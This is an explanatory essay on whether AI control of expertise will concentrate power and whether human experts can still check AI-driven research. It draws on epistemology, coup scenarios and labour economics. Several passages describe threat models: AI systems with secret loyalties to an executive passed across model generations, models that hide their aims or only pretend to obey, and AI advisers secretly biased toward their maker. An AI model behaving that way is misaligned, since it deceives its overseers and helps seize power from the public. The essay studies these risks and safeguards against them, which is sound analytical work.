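# Will AI concentrate power by controlling expertise, and can human experts still check AI-driven research?

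## What experts do for science and for those in power

Expertise is the ability to do and judge specialised work that most people cannot. Governments, armies and companies have long depended on experts, such as engineers who can build a reactor and statisticians who can tell whether a drug works. That dependence gives experts some power over the people they serve. Artificial intelligence (AI) may weaken that power, because AI systems now do a growing share of expert work, including scientific research, and a handful of companies own the most capable systems. Will control of AI expertise concentrate power, so that the ability to decide and to get things done passes to far fewer people, or to AI systems? And will human experts remain a check on research that AI does?

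### Doing the work and judging it

A structural engineer can design a bridge and can also tell whether a colleague's bridge will stand. We call both abilities expertise because the same person usually has both. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman defined an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. Someone who knows only slightly more than a misinformed public does not qualify, nor does someone who has only a reputation for expertise.

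Goldman also distinguished the questions a field exists to answer, such as whether a drug shrinks tumours, from questions about the state of the evidence and what leading researchers think of it. Someone who can answer only the second kind is an expert in a weak sense. A scientist who stopped running experiments and spent the day assessing a machine's experiments might gradually become this weaker kind of expert.

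Whether human experts could still judge research once they no longer do it depends partly on how much harder one task is than the other. The philosopher Neil Levy, in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), remarks that choosing between competing answers arguably takes less expertise than producing one, since the person choosing can build on the points where the answers agree. This is encouraging for human reviewers of AI work, but only when they have competing answers to compare. A reviewer with a single long argument from one AI system has no such points of agreement to start from.

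### Why almost everyone takes experts on trust

Epistemic dependence means relying on someone else's claim without being able to check it. The term comes from the philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), which asks how a layperson can rationally believe something without having any evidence for it. Hardwig concludes that the belief is rational when an expert has the evidence and the layperson has good reason to think that the expert has carried out the necessary inquiry. He also concludes that someone who insisted on checking everything alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

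B's reasons are nonetheless odd, because they do not bear on the proposition itself, and the case for it is no stronger after B learns that A has evidence. A chain of people who vouch for one another must also end with somebody who has the evidence. This requirement makes AI-driven research hard to fit into the analysis, because if an AI system assembles the evidence and no person examines it, the chain ends in a machine. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) start from the dependence Hardwig describes and ask what would justify extending such trust to AI systems. One danger they name is that human peer review of those systems becomes obsolete.

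A layperson may lack the training to carry out an expert's inquiry, or even to see why the expert's reasons are good. Asking a second expert about the first only adds another person to trust. The layperson may hit on a devastating objection, but only someone with the expert's training can tell that it is devastating. The remaining option is to question the expert's motives, by pointing to money, vanity or loyalty to colleagues. Hardwig thinks such attacks matter less among peers, who can test a biased colleague's arguments directly.

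Experts depend on each other in much the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five regional groups then searched more than two million photographs and found 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. All were experimentalists, so none could have made the revisions to theory that the result might require. Hardwig argues that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the community knows it and no individual does. Requiring one person to understand the whole of an AI-driven result would therefore set a higher standard than physics met in 1983, although each part of the physicists' work had someone in the collaboration who understood it.

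### Choosing between experts who disagree

Goldman thought Hardwig was too quick to treat the layperson's trust as blind. He asked how a novice might reasonably trust one expert over another when the two disagree, and examined five kinds of evidence: how each expert argues, how many other experts agree with each, what credentials and appraisals each has received, what interests each has, and how often each has been right before.

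Experts' interests are often the easiest thing to discover about them. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profits had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

Agreement among experts is trickier, and Goldman uses probability theory to show why. Let H be the disputed claim, and read the upright bar as "given that". On learning that expert X believes H, the novice should multiply the odds on H by

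P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false).

If a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice should multiply again, by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

Suppose X believes 90% of true claims of a given kind and 30% of false ones. X's endorsement then triples the odds that such a claim is true. If Y has the same record and works independently, Y's agreement triples the odds again, to nine times the starting point. But if Y would follow X just as readily when X is wrong, Y's agreement adds nothing, and neither does the agreement of any number of followers like Y. Several copies of one AI model that endorse the same result may come close to this case.

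Goldman put most hope in track records. Today a layperson cannot check an astronomer's forecast that Santa Fe will have an eclipse in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such forecasts right must have some special way of knowing, and can then vouch for other experts. The method works for machines as well as people, but it works less well for research whose success only specialists can judge, such as the proof of a theorem.

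Levy accepts that people use Goldman's criteria but denies that novices can use them to escape ignorance. On climate change, a well-prepared industry spokesman can argue as smoothly as a climatologist. The probability argument requires novices to judge whether scientists reached their views independently, but scientists constantly rely on one another, and how much reliance is healthy varies by field. Telling healthy from unhealthy deference takes the expertise that novices lack. Levy thinks the criteria extend trust from sources a person already trusts to new ones, so they help people whose existing trust is well placed. Goldman himself called his conclusion mixed. On either account, the public cannot test experts' claims itself, so it needs a body of competent people who test each other's claims.

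### Three ways in which experts limit power

The expert check is the power of experts to limit others by evaluating claims, by refusing to cooperate, or by disclosing what they know.

Expert evaluation kept thalidomide off the market in the United States. In September 1960 the company Richardson-Merrell applied to the Food and Drug Administration to sell the drug, a sedative already on the market in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist new to the agency, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more while the company pressed her to approve the application. Late in 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, and in March 1962 the company withdrew its application. The outcome depended on both Kelsey's competence and a law that allowed the agency to hold up a drug until the evidence satisfied it.

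Experts can refuse to help those in power. In April 1957, while Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's government sought nuclear arms for the West German army, eighteen leading physicists, including Otto Hahn, Max Born and Werner Heisenberg, declared that they would take no part in making, testing or using atomic weapons. Parliament voted the following year to equip the army with systems that could deliver American warheads. West Germany never built its own bomb, but it had already renounced making one in the treaties of 1954, so it is hard to tell how much the physicists' refusal mattered.

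Disclosure depends on access to what an organisation hides. Jeffrey Wigand, a biochemist, had been head of research at the American tobacco company Brown & Williamson. In 1994 its chief executive told Congress under oath that he believed nicotine was not addictive. In a court deposition in 1995 and a television interview broadcast in 1996, Wigand said that the company knew nicotine was addictive and had used chemical additives to strengthen its effect. Outsiders could have suspected this, but only someone who had worked there and understood the chemistry could say it with authority.

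Experts' powers to refuse work, disclose it and evaluate it depend on different things, so one can fail without the others. A physicist's refusal does little to hinder a government once AI can do the physics, even if the physicist could still find every mistake in the AI's work. Disclosure becomes rarer as fewer people work on a project. Evaluation requires people competent to judge the work and an institution that acts on their judgment.

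### AI that does research

An AI laboratory is a company that develops the most capable general AI models. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a computer, with little human input. An agent asked to test a hypothesis might search the literature, write and run the analysis code, and draft the report.

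Most leading models run on their owners' computers, and the owners can withdraw access. Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model, because its parameters, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, are public. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced models, depending on the capability.

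In AI-driven research, AI systems do most of the work of producing a result, whether or not people choose the question and approve the answer. In *Quo Vadis?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička judged that in the most automated projects, scientists can be left only to set the objective, prompt the system and supervise it. He also listed invented facts, opaque reasoning and a continuing need for human oversight among the limits. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, AI laboratories increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety tests, and the people in charge may struggle to verify that oversight. In 2026, much science still used AI only as an assistant or as a specialised instrument, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold.

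### Who would hold the power

Some of the people who warn that AI will concentrate power expect that power to go to the owners of the systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counts five companies in control of the general models on which other firms build their products, and attributes their position to self-reinforcing advantages in data and computing power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated access could give a few organisations outsized economic or political authority even when the systems behave exactly as their operators intend.

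Other papers are concerned with power concentrating in governments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AI could make non-democratic regimes more stable and turn democracies authoritarian, and that armies under AI control could make coups more likely. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a trade-off in which a government gains control and its people lose it. A government might use laws or contracts to control what AI laboratories make, even if it owns none of them.

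A third view is that power passes to the AI systems themselves, which can happen without a rebellion. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes officials who keep the right to sign every decision while AI systems retrieve, rank, summarise and draft the papers in front of them. The systems then hold control in practice, because they shape what those papers include and leave out. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats AI as a holder of power alongside people, states and enterprises, and lists ways the others can restrain it, from publicly refusing to use it to banning it outright.

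Control need not be zero-sum. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* notes that several parties can lose it at once, as a minister and a chief executive would if they both signed what an AI drafted. Concentrated power is also not catastrophic by itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that anyone who predicts lasting harm has to explain why the available means of correction would fail, and checking by human experts is one of those means.

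### Why the two questions need separate answers

Experts could lose their role even if power stayed dispersed. If open-weight models became good enough to run whole research programmes, and every university, ministry and small company used them, no group would gain much advantage over the others. But journals could fill with results that nobody had the time or training to test.

It is just as possible for experts to keep the ability to check research but lose most of the leverage that comes from being able to refuse to work. Suppose that one company owned the only system able to design new medicines, and that independent pharmacologists examined every compound and caught every error. The science would be sound, but the company would still choose which diseases to work on, who got the medicines and at what price. If the pharmacologists went on strike, the company could still design more medicines.

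The two roles are easiest to separate when a company or a state holds power. They are harder to separate if power passes to the AI systems themselves because people approve drafts they cannot judge. In that case, the failure of expert checking is how the AI systems gain power.

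## The case that control of expertise will concentrate power

People who expect AI to concentrate power usually start from the premise that anyone who wants to govern a country, fight a war or build a weapon needs other people to do the work, and those people can refuse, work slowly, leave or tell others about it. Experts are among the hardest to replace, which gave eighteen physicists some hope of influencing a West German chancellor. If AI systems can do expert work, whoever controls those systems has less need to bargain with experts. Versions of the argument differ on who ends up with the power and how capable AI would have to be.

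### Rulers who no longer need people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the most detailed version of this case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. They point out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that this reliance spreads power through society.

A military coup can succeed with little active support. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which treats a coup as a coordination problem. Most soldiers want to be on the winning side and don't want to shoot their own countrymen. So the plotters seize the radio station, announce that the generals are with them, and wait to see whether anyone contradicts them. A tenth of the army can win this way if the rest believe it has already won. But plotters in established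 democracies can hardly ever recruit that tenth, because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their comrades to be too. Plotters who do succeed then need a functioning country. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power after discontent had spread through the society it was trying to run.

Forethought names three risk factors that could make supporters unnecessary. The first is singular loyalty, meaning an AI workforce that openly obeys one leader. In one of its scenarios, an army buys robots to replace soldiers during a stand-off with a rival power. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, and in the rush nobody settles which takes priority. He need not be planning a coup at this point, since leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient staff.

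An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its institution while working for somebody else. According to "AI-Enabled Coups", the person most likely to create one is the chief executive of an AI laboratory. The executive could replace the laboratory's engineers with obedient AI systems and tell them to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation. Each generation would pass the loyalty on, until some of the systems were running military equipment. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until they have a chance to act on them. According to the report, though, such deception was basic and easy to detect as of April 2025, and installing it in a major model would take so much technical work that someone would notice.

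Exclusive access means that a small group can use an AI capability and everyone else can't. It would be dangerous even if armies never used robots, because the group could design its own weapons, break into military computers, or get far better legal and political advice than its opponents. On this argument, access is likely to narrow because few companies can afford to train the best models, because a laboratory that uses AI to improve its AI could pull far ahead, and because governments might merge the leading projects for security. Access could also narrow inside a laboratory. Laboratories already keep some models from the public, and they have reasons to keep dangerous capabilities from most of their staff, but a chief executive could demand to be exempt from those limits.

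All of this assumes a great deal about AI. The report considers systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, public administration, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. According to the report, many researchers and industry leaders found such systems plausible within five or ten years. By the report's calculations, if AI used computing power as efficiently as the human brain by 2030, companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies. AI systems with singular or secret loyalties would also have to be deployed in armies and ministries before they could support a coup. However, the argument does not require a single leading laboratory, or AI systems that reliably do what their makers want. A plotter might even succeed with a system that was only pretending to obey, and then lose power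 to it.

Experts could lose their leverage with much less than this, because a government could do without its weapons physicists well before it had robot soldiers.

### Who could stop a coup

Competition between laboratories is one safeguard, and Davidson thinks that two independent laboratories would provide much of the available protection. Each could search the other's systems for secret loyalties, and an army could let one company's AI control a robot while the other's could shut it down. But the number of leading laboratories may shrink, and if AI speeds up its own development, a lead of a few months could become enormous. Competition also gives less protection against a head of state. Davidson expects a handful of companies would be in a weak position if a government demanded models without safeguards.

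Courts and armies may resist a takeover better than the scenarios suggest. An army that worries about foreign spies will inspect what it buys, and Davidson concedes, with some hope, that an AI company might find it very hard to keep hidden control over a sprawling military system built by many contractors. This makes a coup by a company less likely, but it does little to stop a president who asks for obedience openly. Davidson suspects that current American law might allow the armed forces to program robots to follow the commander-in-chief. A court could rule against the president, but it depends on other people to carry out its rulings, and AI might replace those people.

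AI systems that refuse unlawful orders would address the danger more directly, and the report recommends them. A robot that reliably refused could be a stronger safeguard than a soldier who fears a court martial. But it is hard to decide what counts as unlawful. In a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about this, and a leader with good AI advice could prepare a persuasive legal case. Some steps towards a coup, such as building a secret loyalty into an AI system, may break no law. If the AI systems deferred to a committee on the meaning of the law, the committee could stage the coup. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, worried instead that AI systems might enforce the law too rigidly. The United States, for example, began with an illegal break from Britain, and its constitution provides for an army and a navy but not an air force. Law-abiding AI is probably still the best of these safeguards,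 provided that no executive can obtain a copy without this restriction.

The report calls the risk of such a coup "alarmingly high" but gives no probability in its main text. Asked about the United States, Davidson told AXRP 10%, "but it's very made up". He thought it likely that a few companies would build extremely capable AI and that their chief executives would face few effective checks. He was less sure that a leader would do something egregious before the world had put checks in place, and that the scheme would then work, and he suggested giving each of these two steps a chance of about 40%. Multiplying them gives 16%, but he added that the total should perhaps be higher because either a company or a head of state could carry out a coup. If each of those routes had a 16% chance and they were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.84², or about 29%. His reasoning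 therefore supports anything from 10% to almost 30%, and he offered no data for the 40%. Readers can conclude from his number only that he considers a coup about as likely as a takeover by AI itself, which he also put at roughly 10%.

### Fewer people who could talk

An AI laboratory might be able to do without most of its researchers long before an army could do without soldiers. It would have an innocent reason to replace them, since AI systems cost less than software engineers and can work around the clock. But it would also lose its staff's connections to the outside world, including former colleagues, friends at universities, and acquaintances who work as journalists or officials. Davidson thinks that a laboratory that asked its staff to keep quiet about a coup would fail, because employees belong to the wider society and will talk about anything so remarkable. Filan added that engineers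 also carry ideas with them when they change employers, which helps to stop any one company from getting far ahead.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much the number of insiders could matter. Suppose that *n* people know a secret, and that each of them discloses it with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the secret survives is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If *p* is 5%, a secret known to 100 people has about a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of staying secret, compared with about 77% (0.95⁵) for one known to five people. The chance falls below one half once 14 people know. The 5% is only an illustration, as nobody has measured the real figure.

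The assumption that insiders decide independently is weak. Insiders at one company sign the same contracts, hold the same shares and often believe in the same mission, so what keeps one of them quiet tends to keep the others quiet. Suppose that in half of all laboratories loyalty is so strong that each insider would disclose with probability 1%, and that in the other half the probability is 9%. The average is still 5%, but a secret among 100 people now survives 18% of the time. In the extreme case, either everyone would talk or nobody would, and adding insiders would not make disclosure more likely. Each insider may also leave disclosure to the others. If doubling the group halves each person's chance of speaking, 100 insiders are no more likely to expose a secret than five.

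| Assumption about the insiders | Secret survives among 5 | Secret survives among 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Each discloses independently, with probability 5% | 77% | 0.6% |
| Half of laboratories at 1% per person, half at 9% | 79% | 18% |
| With probability 5% all would disclose, otherwise none | 95% | 95% |
| 5% per person in the small group, 0.25% in the large one | 77% | 78% |

Large teams protect the public best when their members differ in outlook and circumstances. The last five people in an automated laboratory would probably not be a random sample of its old staff, because the chief executive would have chosen them, perhaps for their loyalty. If each had a 1% chance of speaking out, all five would keep the secret about 95% of the time.

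AI systems might take over some of the whistleblowing. Forethought recommends that laboratories configure their systems to alert independent people when somebody asks for help with a coup, and that they keep records of use for outsiders to inspect. But even if a laboratory runs a million AI agents, copies of one model are close to the all-or-none row of the table, because an executive who finds a way to silence one copy has probably silenced them all. Forethought also wants different human teams to control different stages of development, even after AI could do the whole job. This would slow development somewhat but keep human witnesses involved. It would help only if they understood the work well enough to notice that something was wrong.

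### Know-how that a company can own

Experts also have leverage because they carry their skill in their heads. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University and Zoë Hitzig of OpenAI and Harvard think AI could change this. Their argument starts from Friedrich Hayek's essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), which explained that central planners could not run an economy well because much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places. A shipper knows which vessels are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which opportunities will be gone next week. Such facts would be out of date by the time they reached a planner, and many would not fit into a table of statistics. Hayek therefore wanted the people on the spot to decide, using prices to take account of everyone else's circumstances. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of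 it without having to learn why.

In slides for a September 2025 workshop, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson stated the general rule: "Co-locate knowledge and decision-making." In Hayek's day this meant moving decisions to the people with the knowledge, because the knowledge could not be moved. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI makes it possible to move the knowledge instead. Their model has a headquarters and several local "entrepreneurs", each with know-how that headquarters lacks. The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, identifies two effects of AI in this model. The first is that tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to spell it out, becomes separable from the person who has it. For example, an AI system trained on years of an engineer's repair logs and messages might learn to make diagnoses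 that the engineer could never have explained. The second is that headquarters can process more information, so it can coordinate many sites at once.

The theory of ownership developed by Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore in 1986 and 1990 helps explain why this shifts power. No contract can cover every eventuality, so the owner of an asset decides what to do with it when something unforeseen happens. This right strengthens the owner's position in any bargain. A company can own machines and patents but not employees, so people whose know-how existed only in their heads had bargaining power even if they owned nothing else.

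Suppose a factory earns £10 million a year with its chief engineer and £4 million without her, and she could earn £1 million elsewhere. Together, she and the owner earn 10 − 4 − 1 = £5 million more than they would apart. If they split this evenly, she receives 1 + 2.5 = £3.5 million. Now suppose an AI system trained on her work lets the factory earn £9 million without her. The gain from working together is 10 − 9 − 1 = 0, so she can get no more than the £1 million she would earn elsewhere. If she refuses to work, the factory's earnings now fall by £1 million a year instead of £6 million. An AI system that can replace most of an expert's work would likewise weaken her threat to resign over a dangerous project.

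Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They add that concentrated economic power can lead to concentrated political power, and that people may invest less in their own skills. The engineer in the example would have little reason to spend another ten years learning if the factory could soon do without what she learned. They report that early evidence is largely consistent with their predictions. This is weak support because many American industries were becoming more concentrated decades before language models were used, so the trend could have other causes.

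AI can spread know-how among customers while the company that owns the model still gains. *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs* (2025) predicts that chatbots will help people make better decisions and will reduce differences in who knows what. If every small workshop can consult the equivalent of a good engineer, large firms lose an advantage. But an engineer whose knowledge is available to everybody has no more leverage than one whose employer has captured it.

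Hayek's point also still partly holds, because a record of how somebody ran a factory last year doesn't include the odd noise a pump started making this morning. An AI system would need sensors or people to notice the noise, and if it relies on people, they keep some of their leverage. Law and contracts matter too, because they settle who owns the record of an employee's work. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves discuss choices and conditions that could still favour decentralisation.

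### From knowing to ruling

Experts have long known more than the people who govern them but have rarely governed, so it is not obvious why control of expert knowledge would bring political power. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, accepts that having good AI does not automatically put anyone in charge of an institution, and that people who hold power now will fight to keep it. It suggests three ways that someone with good AI could still gain power: seizing institutions by force or manoeuvre, much as in the coup scenarios; becoming rich enough to ignore institutions; and interfering with other people's ability to understand what is going on.

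Power could concentrate through wealth if AI replaces the many people that large undertakings now need. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Leaders of such organisations have to persuade these people that the work is at least acceptable, but a company with an AI workforce could avoid this. If it also had a temporary monopoly on AI that does research, it might grow faster than everyone else for long enough to become richer than the rest of the world combined. No company today earns even 1% of world output, and 80,000 Hours calls the economic scenarios "quite speculative".

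Interference with understanding is most directly relevant to experts. In one of the profile's scenarios, set in the United States in 2032, the president wants to block a merger between the two largest AI companies. A government council's economic models predict that blocking it would wreck the economy and let China overtake the US. The council's AI systems run on technology from one of the two companies. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about the merger get the same answer, mostly from older products of the same companies. The proposal to block the merger fails without anyone using force.

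This resembles the situation in *The Chancellor Trap*, except that the AI systems secretly serve the company that built them. Independent economists could have helped if they had been able to test the models, but the scenario's less advanced AI cannot detect the bias. 80,000 Hours admits this is the least studied of its three routes, and leaves open how far AI can improve on the persuasion people already face, since existing defences may be quite good.

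The profile also gives reasons why power might stay spread out. AI might reach a ceiling on important skills, or speed up its own development only slightly, so that rivals keep pace. Existing institutions might share out the gains. Someone tempted to seize power might not trust the AI to stay loyal. The timing is also uncertain. The profile cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of all human tasks being automated by 2047. When they were asked about all occupations, which sounds like much the same question, the date was 2116. Because the two answers are almost 70 years apart, the survey is little help in predicting when any of this would happen. The profile also notes that several AI company leaders expect human-level AI within a few years.

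### Power that nobody holds

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their institutions without a coup, even if nobody plots to take control and no AI system seeks power. They think economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. The first is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The second is that institutions depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, and so have to keep them educated and reasonably content. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society so far.

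A government that depends on taxes from skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that recruits its police and soldiers from the general population has to consider whether they would fire on their fellow citizens. Both pressures would weaken if AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the policing. The closest precedent is the rentier state, which depends on income from oil or similar sources. It taxes its citizens little, so it has less reason to listen to them, and it can use the income to keep the elite and the army loyal.

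The economy also depends on people. Wages make up about 60% of American national income and consumer spending about 70%, so firms mostly make what households want. As AI takes over more work, a larger share of spending will come from other buyers, and firms will produce more for them. Competition drives this change because firms that keep people in charge of every decision will tend to lose to firms that don't. People may grow richer even as their influence shrinks, but in a worse outcome AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

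Kulveit and colleagues focus on economies, cultures and states, but say that similar arguments apply to research. A research system that needs human scientists has to train them, publish results in a form they can read, and give them some say over what to study. If it stopped needing them, it would have fewer reasons to do any of this. Whistleblowers could do little about the change, because each step would be public, legal and sensible enough on its own.

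Kulveit and colleagues doubt that institutions can be relied on to restrain one another, even though governments now regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments. They argue that the influence institutions have over one another can serve any purpose. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their wealth to shape policy and public attitudes. A remedy in one place can also create a weakness in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it replaces lost wages, but citizens who used to fund the state now depend on it. Finally, the temptation to replace people exists in every institution at once, so there may be no unaffected institution left to restrain the rest. They believe nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. As a start, they suggest measuring it, for instance by tracking the share of major corporate decisions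 that AI systems make.

The strength of this argument depends largely on the record of rentier states, which is mixed. Norway began pumping oil in the 1970s and remained a democracy. It already had a strong parliament, independent courts and a competent civil service, so institutions that people build while they have leverage may survive some loss of it. But the Norwegian government still needed Norwegians as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that could do without all three, and no country has yet been in that position.

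## The case that AI will spread expertise

Some economists expect much of the leverage that experts lose to go to nurses, paralegals, patients and other people who have had to take an expert's word. In the arguments so far, it all goes to the owner of the AI system.

### Computers and the experts they favoured

The economist David Autor (2024) opens *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* with a 2005 claim by Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the browser company Netscape, that a 14-year-old in Romania or Bangalore had all the information and software needed to apply knowledge freely. Autor thinks computers instead favored doctors, lawyers and other elite experts, because information is only an input to decisions and these experts made the decisions. Easier access to information made them more accurate and productive, and their pay rose steeply. Computers also took over the rule-following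 work of clerks and typists. Many people who would once have done that work ended up in cleaning, catering or security, where pay is low because almost anyone can do the job.

Autor argues that AI could reverse this because it learns from examples, so it can help with cases that no set of rules covers. People with some relevant training could then make decisions that only elite experts make now. Doctors would lose some of their monopoly over medical care, and lawyers would lose some of theirs over legal documents.

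Autor's main example, which predates AI, is the nurse practitioner. In the United States, nurse practitioners are registered nurses with an additional master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, as only physicians once could. Their number nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median salary reached $125,900. Electronic records helped them make better decisions, but Autor gives most of the credit to institutions. From the 1960s, nurses and doctors set up training programmes and a certification scheme, and fought the American Medical Association over the rules on who may practise. Even an AI system that diagnosed perfectly would not by itself change the rules on who may prescribe.

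Autor also thinks AI will help only people who already have a foundation to build on. He imagines replacing the fuse box in his 19th-century house using a YouTube video, then finding partway through that his fuse box differs slightly from the one shown. An electrician would know what to do next. He calls his thesis "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable", and warns that if AI made human expertise worthless, most wealth would go to the owners of AI patents. He therefore accepts that power could concentrate, but denies that the technology makes this inevitable.

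### Questioning the expert

In *Power to the laypeople!*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) thinks experts have "intellectual market power" because laypeople cannot easily compare their claims with those of other experts, just as a firm has market power when customers cannot easily compare its product with a rival's. In 2020 the French scientist Didier Raoult promoted hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. His first study did not assign treatment at random and left out several treated patients who had done badly. His second had 80 treated patients and no control group. Few laypeople could have spotted these flaws, and Raoult used his status to dismiss critics. Page argues that using status in this way works less well now that anyone can ask a chatbot about the drug and get an answer in plain English.

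Raoult is an easy case for a chatbot, because other scientists have since tested the drug and a journal has retracted his first paper. The chatbot only has to summarise their work. In March 2020 it would have had much less to summarise, though it might still have pointed out that a study needs a control group.

Autor's and Page's arguments both work only if access to an answer gives people some ability to judge it. It might, because a patient can ask a chatbot to explain a term, give the best argument against a treatment, or say what evidence would settle the matter. Hardwig thought that a layperson who raised a devastating objection could not tell that it was devastating, but a chatbot might be able to explain why it was.

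Mint's *AI's expertise paradox mustn't get lost in India's enthusiasm for AI diffusion* (2026) takes the opposing view, on which Page's layperson has only gained another adviser to trust. A cardiologist who asks a chatbot about drug interactions will notice a wrong answer, but a patient who gets the same confident text has nothing to compare it with. The chatbot may back down when challenged, but the patient has to know enough to challenge it.

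Goldman's calculation implies that another adviser can still be useful if it is reliable and independent. It is also easier to learn how often a chatbot is right than to learn medicine. But people may also stop trusting experts who deserve their trust. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, the economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) argues that AI agents disrupt the trust that lets people draw on experts' understanding.

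### Which tasks the machine takes

AI could open an occupation to more people or make it smaller and more specialised. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, explain this with two assumptions. First, expertise is hierarchical, so an air traffic controller could work as a crossing guard, but a crossing guard could not direct aircraft. Second, a job is a bundle of tasks, and a worker must be able to do all the ones that have not been automated. The effect of automation then depends on whether it removes the expert tasks or the inexpert ones.

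Accounting clerks mostly lost tasks that required little expertise. Computers took over basic bookkeeping, and clerks spent more of their time on problems that required training. Fewer people qualified for the job, and those who did earned more. Inventory clerks used to check stock against specifications and calculate prices. Computers took over these tasks, which required comparatively more expertise, and left the clerks with counting, stocking and weighing, which many more people could do.

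| Occupation in the United States | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Typical real hourly pay in 1980 | Typical real hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Jobs for accounting clerks fell by 31% while their pay rose by 39%, and jobs for inventory clerks rose by 175% while their pay fell by 13%. Other forces probably contributed, such as the growth of warehousing, and Autor and Thompson acknowledge that employers may have needed less bookkeeping once it became more productive. But they find the same pattern across 303 occupations. They measured expertise using official job descriptions, counting a task as more expert if its description used rare words from a particular field.

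The theory complicates Autor's hopes, because automating an occupation's expert tasks opens it to more people without making them experts. Thompson told MIT Sloan that taxi drivers once relied on their knowledge of local streets, and that satellite navigation brought lower wages and many more drivers. Navigation has also made it easier to replace a driver who refuses to work. Nurse practitioners kept their bargaining power because they had to learn medicine to enter the profession. If AI does the routine parts of research and leaves the judging to scientists, they may fare like accounting clerks, with fewer but more valuable jobs. If AI does the judging too, more people could run a research project, but none of them would have much bargaining power.

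### Do non-experts gain?

The best-known early evidence comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents who received an AI assistant at different times. The assistant raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by 15% on average. A 2023 version of the study put the gain for novices and less skilled agents at 34%. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

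The assistant had learned from the conversations of successful agents and seems to have passed their methods on to beginners. This is the spread of expertise that Autor hoped for. The assistant also gave the employer know-how it could keep even if those agents left.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern, with some complications, in an experiment that the online retailer Alibaba ran in early 2024 with 5,940 support agents in their first year. About half, chosen at random, could use an assistant that drafted diagnoses and solutions. Access to it cut the time needed to identify a customer's problem by 8% and raised ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. However, about 38% of customers came back with the same problem within three days whether or not the agent had access, so ratings were a poor guide to whether the advice had worked. Weaker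 agents gained most, but the gap also narrowed because the top fifth did worse. They received lower ratings and saw more customers return, possibly because the assistant disrupted the way they handled several chats at once.

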